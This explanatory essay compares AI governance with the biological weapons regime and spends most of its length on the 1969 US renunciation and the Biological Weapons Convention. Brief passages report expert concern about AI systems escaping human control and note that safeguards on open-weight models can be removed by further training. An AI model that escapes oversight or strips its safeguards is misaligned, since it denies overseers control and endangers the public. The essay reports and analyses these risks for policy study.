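# Should AI be governed like biological weapons because it shifts power between nations?

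## What is being compared

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or poisons that living things produce, to kill or disable people, animals or crops. The United States gave up its own in 1969, partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would have weakened its position. Three years later governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) calls for similar containment because it too can shift power between nations. Containment means policies that aim to stop people from building, spreading or using a technology, rather than managing its ordinary use. Others reply that AI is more like electricity than anthrax, and that it makes no sense to treat AI as a weapon when hospitals, banks and schools all use it.

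Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, made the case for the biological model in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit, had recently called for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI. Javorsky writes that the public first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb, then saw the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and nuclear power never recovered. In biology, by contrast, rival superpowers agreed in 1972 to ban weapons she describes as "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible", and a civilian industry grew up under strict rules and produced mRNA vaccines at record speed during the COVID-19 pandemic. She describes the industry's success as following the ban but gives little evidence that the ban caused it. Medicine had regulators well before 1972, and the industry might have grown much as it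 did without the treaty.

On the other side, Horowitz and Kahn call AI a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all" in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a June 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers. They would govern it through bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, because they think its uses are too broad and its ingredients too hard to withhold for anything like nuclear controls to work.

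These two positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Both reject the nuclear model, and Horowitz and Kahn do not discuss the biological one. One of the regulators they hold up as an example, the US Food and Drug Administration, oversees much of the industry that Javorsky admires. Neither article argues that governments should contain AI because it shifts power between nations. Javorsky writes that leaders stopped seeing biological weapons as a way to win an arms race and came to see them as a threat to humanity, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the weapons threatened one country's lead. The argument from national power is separate and requires a few terms of its own.

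### The terms

The leading power is the state with the greatest military and technological advantage in the period under discussion. It was the United States in 1969 and still is in 2026.

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes. That label covers trucks and fertiliser as well as uranium, so it matters more how easily the harmful uses can be separated from the rest. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and that the United States has based energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on that distinction. The same writer finds no such distinction in AI. Biology looks more like AI in this respect, because much of the knowledge that could be used to make a weapon is also used in medical research.

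Economists usually use "general-purpose technology" as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined it in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. Many industries use such a technology, it has room to keep improving, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive, which leads to further inventions. The paper's examples are the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet.

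Biological weapons are a class of weapon, while AI is a whole field of technology, so the question compares two different kinds of thing. AI is more comparable to biotechnology, and a biological weapon to a particular hostile use of AI, such as a system that attacks power grids. Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not show that it is safe, though. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI can resemble nuclear technology in its worst outcomes and, at the same time, the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects.

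The official definition of "weapon of mass destruction" is based on destructive effect. A United Nations commission wrote it in 1948 to cover atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) reprints it. AI fits this definition badly because a model destroys nothing until someone uses it. But governments also stretch the label for their own reasons. In December 2025, a White House executive order applied it to illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, calling the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", as Beck (2025) reported in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*. A government could apply the label to AI in the same way, without any new evidence about AI.

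An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can get round its safeguards, for instance by training it further. Unlike containment of uranium, containment of AI therefore has a deadline, because it hardly works once such a model has been released.

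### Four kinds of policy

"Treat it like a biological weapon" could mean quite different things. One is renunciation, in which a state gives up a capability whether or not others do, as the United States did with its offensive biological weapons in 1969.

Denial means that a state keeps a capability and tries to stop others from getting it. The United States does this with export controls on advanced AI chips. Denial works best when the capability depends on a scarce input that a few suppliers can withhold, such as enriched uranium.

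A purpose-based prohibition bans a technology for hostile purposes but allows peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention is one, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to arm a missile. Arms control lawyers call this rule the "general purpose criterion", which is unrelated to general-purpose technologies despite the similar name.

Ordinary regulation by standards sets conditions on how people build and use the technology, on the assumption that they will do both. Horowitz and Kahn recommend several examples, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for air travel.

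States combine these policies. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons first and later joined the purpose-based prohibition. The choice between renunciation and denial still matters a great deal for AI. If Washington renounced an AI capability, American companies would have to stop building it, whereas under denial they would continue and the burden would fall on China and other rivals. Both policies count as containment, but the United States chose renunciation in 1969, so anyone who cites that decision in support of chip controls is using an example of renunciation to justify denial.

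### Three meanings of "like bioweapons"

People who compare AI with biological weapons may be making any of three claims, and they often slide between them.

One concern is that AI helps people make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is less clear how much this adds to the danger in practice. Earlier studies that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found small effects or none, while a more recent one found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Some experts think equipment, materials and hands-on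 skill remain serious obstacles. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

Another claim is that AI is as dangerous as biological weapons, however the harm comes about. Javorsky mostly argues this. She cites a survey in which 36 percent of AI researchers felt that AI could cause a catastrophe on a nuclear scale. Much of this fear concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues report that experts are divided on this risk. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities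 or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

For the argument from 1969, the relevant claim is that AI affects which nations are strong, as biological weapons did or threatened to do. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes one version of this claim. It predicts "proliferation by default" as the price of AI capable of weapons work falls. It points to cryptography, which governments once controlled for strategic reasons but which spread widely once computing power was cheap. If that is right, weaker states and small groups gain on the strong. But AI might also add most to the power of whoever is already ahead, and "shifts power" covers both outcomes.

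The claim about rank also assumes that biological weapons have strategic value, which not everyone accepts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of AI governance with earlier arms control, argues that restraint succeeded because the weapons have limited strategic value, being unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. The two views are partly compatible, since a weapon of little use to a superpower might still let a poor state threaten one.

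One example shows that some of the three claims can be true without the others. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Suppose a developer built a model that was equally good at hacking but left data about pathogens out of its training, as some developers already do, and that the filtering worked, which is not guaranteed. The model would be of little use to someone making a biological weapon, and it would not necessarily threaten deaths on the scale of an epidemic. Yet a government with sole access to it could read its rivals' secrets and disable their networks, and so gain power relative to them. If every government and every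 criminal group got the same model on the same day, the advantage to any one state would shrink, and the total damage might well grow.

The claims also call for different remedies. A narrow agreement could address the worry that AI helps people make weapons. James Lewis, in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers a political commitment by China, Russia and the United States not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, as a supplement to the 1972 treaty. Lewis thinks the three presidents are unlikely to give it the support it needs for now, but such a deal would leave the rest of AI alone. Someone worried about loss of control has to worry about the leading power's own systems as much as its rivals'. If the concern is rank among nations, a state that expects to gain from AI has no reason based on rank to contain it, even if there is evidence that AI helps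 with pathogens or could escape control.

### Why the choice of analogy matters

The US president and the Department of Energy have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, according to the Angry Planet podcast's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

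The fullest study of the habit, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of those works usually object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose one. Hatz accepts the difference but thinks it matters less than the critics suppose, because an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It can make a drastic proposal open to discussion, because serious people once made a similar one. It can also provide a warning, as with the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is among the 43, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan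 as a way to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

That lesson bears directly on any plan to contain AI to preserve the existing order of nations, and it holds despite all the differences between uranium and software. But Hatz included only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history, so her sample leans towards people who already find that history useful. Her review shows how scholars use the analogy, not whether the resulting advice is good. She also repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she reviewed, that nuclear history is a sample of one.

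## Why the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, consulted for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and chose to study chemical and biological weapons instead. This took him to Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army's biological weapons centre. He described the visit six decades later in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. A colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high, with false windows, where the Army made anthrax spores. Meselson asked why the country needed them. The colonel answered that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon, meaning one used against a whole country and not just troops on a battlefield.

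Meselson saw the low price of biological weapons, which a planner would normally count in their favour, as the reason to give them up. If anthrax was cheap for the United States, it would be cheap for everyone, and the country with the most expensive arsenal had the most to lose from that. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked. He reasoned that the United States should want strategic weapons to stay so expensive that nobody else could afford them. The next best outcome would be for only America's friends to have them.

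The United States already had a vast nuclear arsenal in 1963. If hydrogen bombs fell to a dollar each, it would save a great deal of money but could threaten hardly anyone it did not already threaten. Dozens of poorer governments, however, would gain the power to destroy American cities, so the United States, as the leading power, would lose by the change. Anthrax, if it worked as the colonel hoped, would be a levelling technology of the same sort, one that reduces the leading power's advantage by giving weaker states or groups a cheap capability.

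Part of the horror in this example has little to do with a country's power relative to others. Small countries would also dread hydrogen bombs that cost a dollar, because their neighbours would buy them. But Meselson's ranking of the outcomes reflects the national interest. He puts an American monopoly first, while someone who cared only about the danger to humanity would presumably prefer a world without such weapons.

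This argument for renunciation also assumes that American work makes the weapon easier or more tempting for others to get. Otherwise, the government could keep its own anthrax while trying to stop other countries from getting it. Meselson seems to think the assumption is right. He says in the interview that the main obstacle to a biological weapons programme is deciding to have one, because the rest is not so difficult, and that even public warnings about the weapons may give people ideas.

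### The argument before the review

Meselson recalls that the agency's director, William Foster, urged McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, to look into biological weapons, and that Bundy was too busy and handed the job back. Meselson told this story long after the event and had been on the winning side, but a Pentagon memorandum from the time broadly supports him. The memorandum, reprinted in Mauroni's (2014) collection of declassified documents, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, describes an effort to form a national policy, which the agency started in November 1963 with Bundy's approval. A footnote links this effort to a probable exchange between Foster and Bundy on October 29 and November 5.

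Those dates fall before Kennedy's assassination, but Meselson remembers having to persuade President Johnson. He also remembers that no group across the government was assigned to think about the problem, but the Pentagon circulated a draft policy in December 1964 and the State Department circulated another in May 1965, though the effort then petered out.

The closest match to Meselson's argument is a paper that the agency circulated in April 1966. Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, said it started from the hypothesis that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons to new states was "prima facie, not in the national interest". The agency complained that neither of the earlier drafts had paid enough attention to this. It worried most about developing countries and cited signs of interest from Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. Somebody in the government was therefore making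 Meselson's main point three years before Nixon acted, though it is unclear whether Meselson's papers influenced this one.

The agency did not reach his conclusion. It proposed that the United States should help no other state acquire such weapons, control information tightly, and seek an agreement against their spread once a nuclear agreement was in place. Washington would continue exchanging technical data with Britain, Canada, Australia and France but take on no new partners. Eliminating the weapons would have to wait until there was an adequate way to check compliance. This policy was mostly denial, with an exception for close allies that resembles Meselson's second-best outcome. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reasoned about nuclear weapons in much the same way. In a strategy paper from the same period, they called the spread of independent nuclear forces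 "basically deleterious to US security interests", but they had no intention of giving up their own.

Meselson put part of his case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session on April 30, 1969. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed much of the testimony the following January as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Meselson called biological arms "ridiculous weapons" for use between nuclear powers, because an attack would take days to produce casualties, would leave the victim's missiles untouched, and might not work at all. But he said they held "certain advantages for poor countries, small countries" that had no nuclear weapons.

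These two claims fit together, because a superpower should welcome the end of a weapon that is useless to it and of some use to its weaker rivals. But Meselson gave the point about poor countries only a few sentences. He gave far more attention to how unpredictable the weapons were, the risk that an outbreak would escape control, and the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war, which the United States had signed but never ratified.

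The transcript also provides a check on Meselson's memory. In the interview he recalls that Senator Fulbright, who chaired the committee, feared the Soviet Union could get round American missile defences with a biological attack, and the transcript shows that Fulbright did ask about this. But Meselson also says that Ronald Reagan had just proposed the missile defences, which is wrong by more than a decade. He seems to be more reliable about what people argued than about who was in office.

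### The 1969 review

In the spring of 1969, Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, urged the National Security Council to review the country's chemical and biological weapons programmes immediately, as the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows. The council is where the president settles foreign and defence policy with his senior advisers. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended that Nixon agree. On May 28, National Security Study Memorandum 59 directed officials to study the weapons programmes, the ideas for using the weapons and their effect on relations with allies. Nixon said afterwards that nobody had done such a review in over 15 years.

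The Pentagon's delay in finishing its share slowed the work, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October 5. A group drawn from several departments delivered a 47-page draft on October 15, and Kissinger's staff summarized the issue in ten pages for his committee's meeting on October 30. The Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* records their view that small amounts of a biological weapon could infect a huge area, but that the effects were hard to confine or predict. The weapons were also "relatively inexpensive", and virtually any industrial nation could make them. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They would add little to an all-out nuclear war and were too slow for retaliation.

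The president's science advisers agreed. Vincent McRae of the White House science office told the October meeting that commanders would rarely choose such weapons, because of the incubation period and the wide variation in people's reactions to infection. He added that there was little data on how well they would work, even in the military's own example of an attack on an island. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, said in November that the effects of an attack might take two weeks to appear and that retaliating might take two more.

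The Pentagon was divided. Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep everything, including lethal agents, and they opposed any promise not to use them first. They thought that having the weapons might deter an enemy from using them. If deterrence failed, a president without biological weapons would have to respond with either a massive conventional attack or a nuclear one. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Chiefs in October, added that a strict nuclear arms agreement might one day leave the United States facing a Soviet biological arsenal without a comparable weapon. Nobody could verify what the Soviets had. Keeping the weapons was also cheap. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days,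 but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

On November 17 Kissinger sent Nixon four options:

- keep a full capability, including lethal weapons
- keep only incapacitating weapons, meant to make people ill without killing many of them
- keep research for both attack and defence
- keep research for defence only, with enough offensive work to guard against surprise

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported research for defence only, and Kissinger recommended it too.

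The National Security Council met the next afternoon for a little under two hours. Wheeler presented the case for keeping the stockpile, which he measured "in terms of pounds, not tons". After DuBridge questioned its value for retaliation, Wheeler largely conceded, saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme directed at defence. Kissinger remarked that the supposedly incapacitating weapons would kill anyone who did not have two nurses. Laird later said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the country should renounce them. William Rogers, the secretary of state, observed that there was not much disagreement.

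On November 25, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, confine its research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and dispose of its stocks. He also backed the principles of a British draft treaty that led to the 1972 convention. His stated reason was that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which Kissinger issued to the departments the same day, allowed research into offensive aspects where defence required it. It also kept the chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation, with a promise not to use it first.

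The announcement left out toxins, the poisons that living things produce, some of which chemists can also synthesise. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them as chemical weapons, while the State Department wanted to give them up entirely. According to Meselson, Kissinger favoured a compromise that would ban toxins from living organisms but allow synthetic ones. Nixon renounced all toxins in February 1970. Meselson had written a paper on the question, in which he quoted a Washington Post editorial writer who asked how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Nixon had promised only not to use nerve gas first, but the contrast was still embarrassing. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the paper's section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon.

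### Weighing the causes

Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in a 2009 case study for the National Defense University, list several reasons for the 1969 decision. The weapons had little value on the battlefield, and nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack instead. Officials also feared that other countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", which was Meselson's argument too. Public opinion had turned against the programme, and the administration wanted to protect its chemical weapons and its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The declassified papers support some of these reasons much better than others.

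By far the most evidence supports two explanations, that biological weapons had little military value and that nuclear weapons could take their place. Officials raised both in the staff summary, the October meeting and Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon, and at the council itself Laird and DuBridge said that the weapons were poor for deterrence or retaliation. Tucker complicates this account in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, where he wrote that Nixon ended the programme just as it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". But a programme can succeed technically and still produce weapons that commanders do not want. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the services in its products, since they could not plan attacks with a weapon whose effects they could not predict.

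Mauroni, who thinks chemical and biological weapons had a real place in Cold War deterrence, calls the availability of nuclear weapons as a substitute a "popular but insufficient" explanation for the decision. He asks whether the president would really have escalated to nuclear war if an enemy had used germs on American troops. This is a reasonable objection to the policy, but it doesn't refute the nuclear explanation of why officials chose it, because they had concluded that retaliating with germs would come too late to help.

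The weapons' low value does not fully explain why Nixon renounced them publicly. A government can neglect a weapon without renouncing it, and $7 million a year was very little to the Pentagon. Kissinger hinted at this option in October, when he said that the low priority of the biological programme was itself "a form of tacit arms control". The other reason for a public renunciation seems to have been political.

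Laird told the council bluntly that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, and that the country was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. He had good reason to worry. In March 1968 some 6,000 sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological warfare. In November 1969, Congress cut off funds for open-air tests of lethal agents unless the government could show a vital need for them. Laird wanted the public to see the two programmes as separate, and the first item of the decision memorandum abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare". Nixon told the meeting that public relations were very important and asked for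 a positive statement that would show "the right leadership". He also insisted that the United States needed tear gas and would use it.

Public pressure alone cannot have been enough, because it was at least as strong against nerve gas and the use of tear gas in Vietnam, and Nixon kept both. He gave up biological weapons, the one category his advisers thought the United States could do without.

The evidence that the power argument mattered in 1969 is much weaker. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire a biological capability before a nuclear one, and everyone agreed that they could. This is Meselson's premise, and Kissinger may well have got it from him. But nobody concluded that the United States should therefore want the weapons gone, and the next speaker turned to how effective the weapons would be in air-conditioned buildings.

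The paper that the departments prepared for the November meeting gives three arguments against keeping a lethal biological capability: the weapons were hard to control, the country did not need them for deterrence, and they limited its freedom in arms control talks. It does not mention the danger that other states would copy the United States. Officials knew this argument, because the same paper includes, under tear gas, the concern that using the gas in combat could lower the barriers to the spread of chemical weapons. Kissinger's memorandum of November 17 also omits the argument from its summary of the case against keeping biological weapons, and nobody raised it at the council meeting on the 18th.

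The argument's absence from Nixon's public statement proves little, because a president could hardly announce that he was giving up a weapon to stop poor countries from becoming dangerous. Officials could be more candid in top secret papers. The missing argument also seems unlikely to be in a file that is still closed. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department volume reports that the declassification review withheld no document in full and removed a paragraph or more from only 12.

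It is quite possible that Meselson made the dollar-bomb argument to Kissinger in private and that Kissinger found it persuasive. Meselson says that he ran into Kissinger at Boston airport after Nixon's election, that Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and that he promised Kissinger some papers. The Nixon Foundation also describes the meeting, though its account may come from Meselson. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, a list of key documents, includes only one paper that he circulated that year, and it is about the Geneva Protocol. Meselson also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger told him that it had made a big impression on the president. If it had, Nixon may have been sincere when he talked about global epidemics.

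Chemical weapons offer a rough test of whether Nixon gave up biological weapons for fear that they would help weaker states catch up with stronger ones. Nerve gas was also within reach of states that could not build a nuclear bomb, and Mauroni notes that chemical weapons were also called the "poor man's atomic bomb". One would expect the same fear to count against them, yet Nixon kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents because his advisers thought they deterred the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical attack takes far larger quantities, which makes it a more expensive way to kill large numbers of people. Still, Nixon's decisions about the two kinds of weapon matched their military usefulness more closely than their price.

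Nixon would probably have made the same decision even if nobody had worried that biological weapons would let other countries cheaply acquire something as destructive as a hydrogen bomb. The weapons' low military value and the nuclear deterrent were reason enough to end the offensive programme, and Nixon did so publicly because he wanted to save chemical weapons and win some credit abroad. It is much harder to believe that the worry about power would have been enough without those reasons. When the arms control agency relied on it in 1966, it recommended that the United States keep its weapons and discourage everyone else from having them. This makes the 1969 decision a weaker precedent for containing AI, because the United States gave up something its own advisers considered nearly useless to it, and few people in Washington would say that about AI.

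Meselson's argument is a better reason for wanting other countries to follow. A state with no use for a weapon loses nothing by scrapping it and gains if poorer rivals scrap theirs. Richard Pedersen of the State Department came close to saying this at the October meeting. He suggested that once the United States had limited itself, it could argue for a treaty on the basis of "what we would get out of it".

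## What the biological weapons ban covers and how well it has held

Britain first proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1968, a year before Nixon endorsed the idea. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to ban chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its official custodians. VERTIC (2025), a London organisation that helps governments implement treaties, reports that Kiribati became the 189th party in May 2025. Among the major arms treaties, only those on nuclear and chemical weapons have more members.

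### A ban on purposes

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, governments promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The promise also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Article I does not mention using the weapons, which the Geneva Protocol already prohibited. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) gives the text on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

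Suppose a company grows a dangerous bacterium in a fermenter, a steel tank like a brewer's, to make a vaccine. The convention allows this. If the company later grows the same bacterium in the same tank for a general who wants to put it in missiles, the first batch for him is already a violation, even if nobody ever fires a missile. An inspector would see the same tank and the same organism in both cases. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to check how much the plant makes compared with the doses ordered, where the product goes next, and who is paying. Lewis recalls in CEPA that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early attempts at control.

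Article I contains no list of forbidden microbes and no maximum amounts. It therefore covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, and governments did not have to rewrite it when genetic engineering arrived. But nobody can measure whether a country has violated it. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), an international law article, calls the convention "fundamentally flawed" and blames compromises that the great powers made for their own security.

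The purpose test also leaves much dangerous work legal, because a country may grow lethal agents to test its vaccines and protective suits. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the spores came from a programme the convention permits.

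The treaty never tried to contain biotechnology itself. *BWC Article X* (2025) describes members' duty under that article to cooperate and give the broadest possible access to biology for peaceful purposes. In 1972, the year the convention opened for signature, scientists in California first joined DNA from different organisms, and genetic engineering grew into a worldwide industry over the next few decades. The technology has reached even very isolated countries. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports in its annual review of compliance with arms treaties that North Korea can engineer organisms using CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Another article of the treaty forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, so a government that exports a fermenter has to judge what the buyer wants it for.

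### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's custodians, committed the largest known violation. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and within about two years of signing the convention it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug organisation that concealed a great expansion of the work. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen national programmes since 1900, most of which had fewer than 100 staff and no effective weapon. Biopreparat also made real medicines, which gave it excellent cover because the legality of such work under the treaty depends on its purpose.

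In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly the next year, but it had no right to inspect the laboratory. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which convinced nearly everyone that the anthrax had come from there.

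Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. American intelligence had known something about it but grossly underestimated its size. According to Cross and Carus, a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had belonged to the treaty while running the biggest biological weapons programme in history, which continued for 17 years after the treaty took effect. An accident that killed dozens of people did not expose it.

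The American renunciation helped produce a treaty, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet weapons scientists assumed the Americans were still working in secret. People hiding a programme probably find it easy to believe that their rivals are hiding one too. Nixon had also kept defensive laboratories open, and from a distance these looked much like what the Soviets were trying to conceal.

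A more convincing signal might not have worked. The Soviet programme began before the American one, so it had not needed an American example. Cross and Carus think that the few large military programmes owed most to internal politics, bureaucracy and fear of rivals. Soviet motives are especially unclear, because historians have found so little written doctrine that they cannot tell whether the army ever worked out how to use the weapons in battle. Some Soviet planners may have liked the idea of their country being the only superpower with them.

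Other countries did not quickly follow the American lead either. By Cross and Carus's count, the number of offensive programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the United States had stopped and the convention had taken effect. The United States could accept this because it still had nuclear weapons. A leading power that gives up a weapon in the hope that rivals will follow should therefore be able to cope if they don't.

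### Why there are no inspectors

The chemical and nuclear treaties have inspectors, but the convention has none. From 1994 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol, or supplementary agreement, that would have required governments to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

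Meselson, who was part of the American delegation at one of the negotiating meetings, blames the drug industry's trade association. In the Statecraft interview, he says the association assumed that factory visits would be bad for business and, as far as he knows, never asked any chief executives. When he asked Roy Vagelos of Merck over lunch, Vagelos replied, "We would welcome verification!" Vagelos explained that drug companies have few secrets in their factories, because they spend their money on research, clinical trials and marketing, and patents protect their products. By the time they spoke, the United States had already pulled out.

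This story has problems. Vagelos had retired from Merck in 1994, so a lunch after the talks collapsed shows only what one former chief executive thought at least seven years after leaving. Meselson describes the association as brand new, but it dates from 1958 and had only changed its name. Vagelos also said that Merck would never let inspectors into its research laboratories, which is a serious exception because peaceful and hostile work are hardest to tell apart at the research stage.

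The chemical industry was more cooperative. Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee to help negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that they helped design its inspections. Part of their motive was to repair the industry's reputation after *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. The comparison suggests that industry support can matter a great deal to a verification scheme, but it doesn't prove that drug companies' opposition caused the biological weapons scheme to fail.

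Others suspected that Washington wanted to protect its own secrets. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the government had been running classified defensive projects, including one in which the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was legal because its purpose was defensive, though inspectors might have disagreed.

Mahley's doubt about catching cheats has some independent support. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who describes an arms control "dead zone" for technologies that are deeply integrated into the civilian economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Verifying limits on them has to be very intrusive and expensive, and may still miss violations. But this casts more doubt on whether inspections would have found a small hidden programme than on whether they would have found something like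 Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of employees.

The drug industry probably made the protocol easier to reject, but it probably wasn't the main reason the protocol failed. The Bush administration also abandoned the Kyoto climate agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that year, and might well have refused inspections regardless of Merck's position.

Meselson thinks an unverified treaty is still worth having, for a reason he learned from a Soviet negotiator. In the negotiator's example, a committee is deciding whether to start a biological weapons programme, and everyone is in favour until the foreign ministry's representative asks what will happen if other countries find out. This is plausible for governments that care about keeping their word. It's an odd argument from a Soviet official, though, since any such objection evidently failed to stop the Soviet programme. Meselson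 also warns that a weak inspection scheme could be worse than none, because critics would tell everyone how easy it was to cheat.

### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the convention. It believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and it points to costly renovations in 2024 at a military institute near Moscow that once turned viruses into weapons. The department thinks that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but finds it hard to tell some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from prohibited work. It says that China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It lacks the information to say whether China destroyed that programme, and it is worried by Chinese military research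 on toxins.

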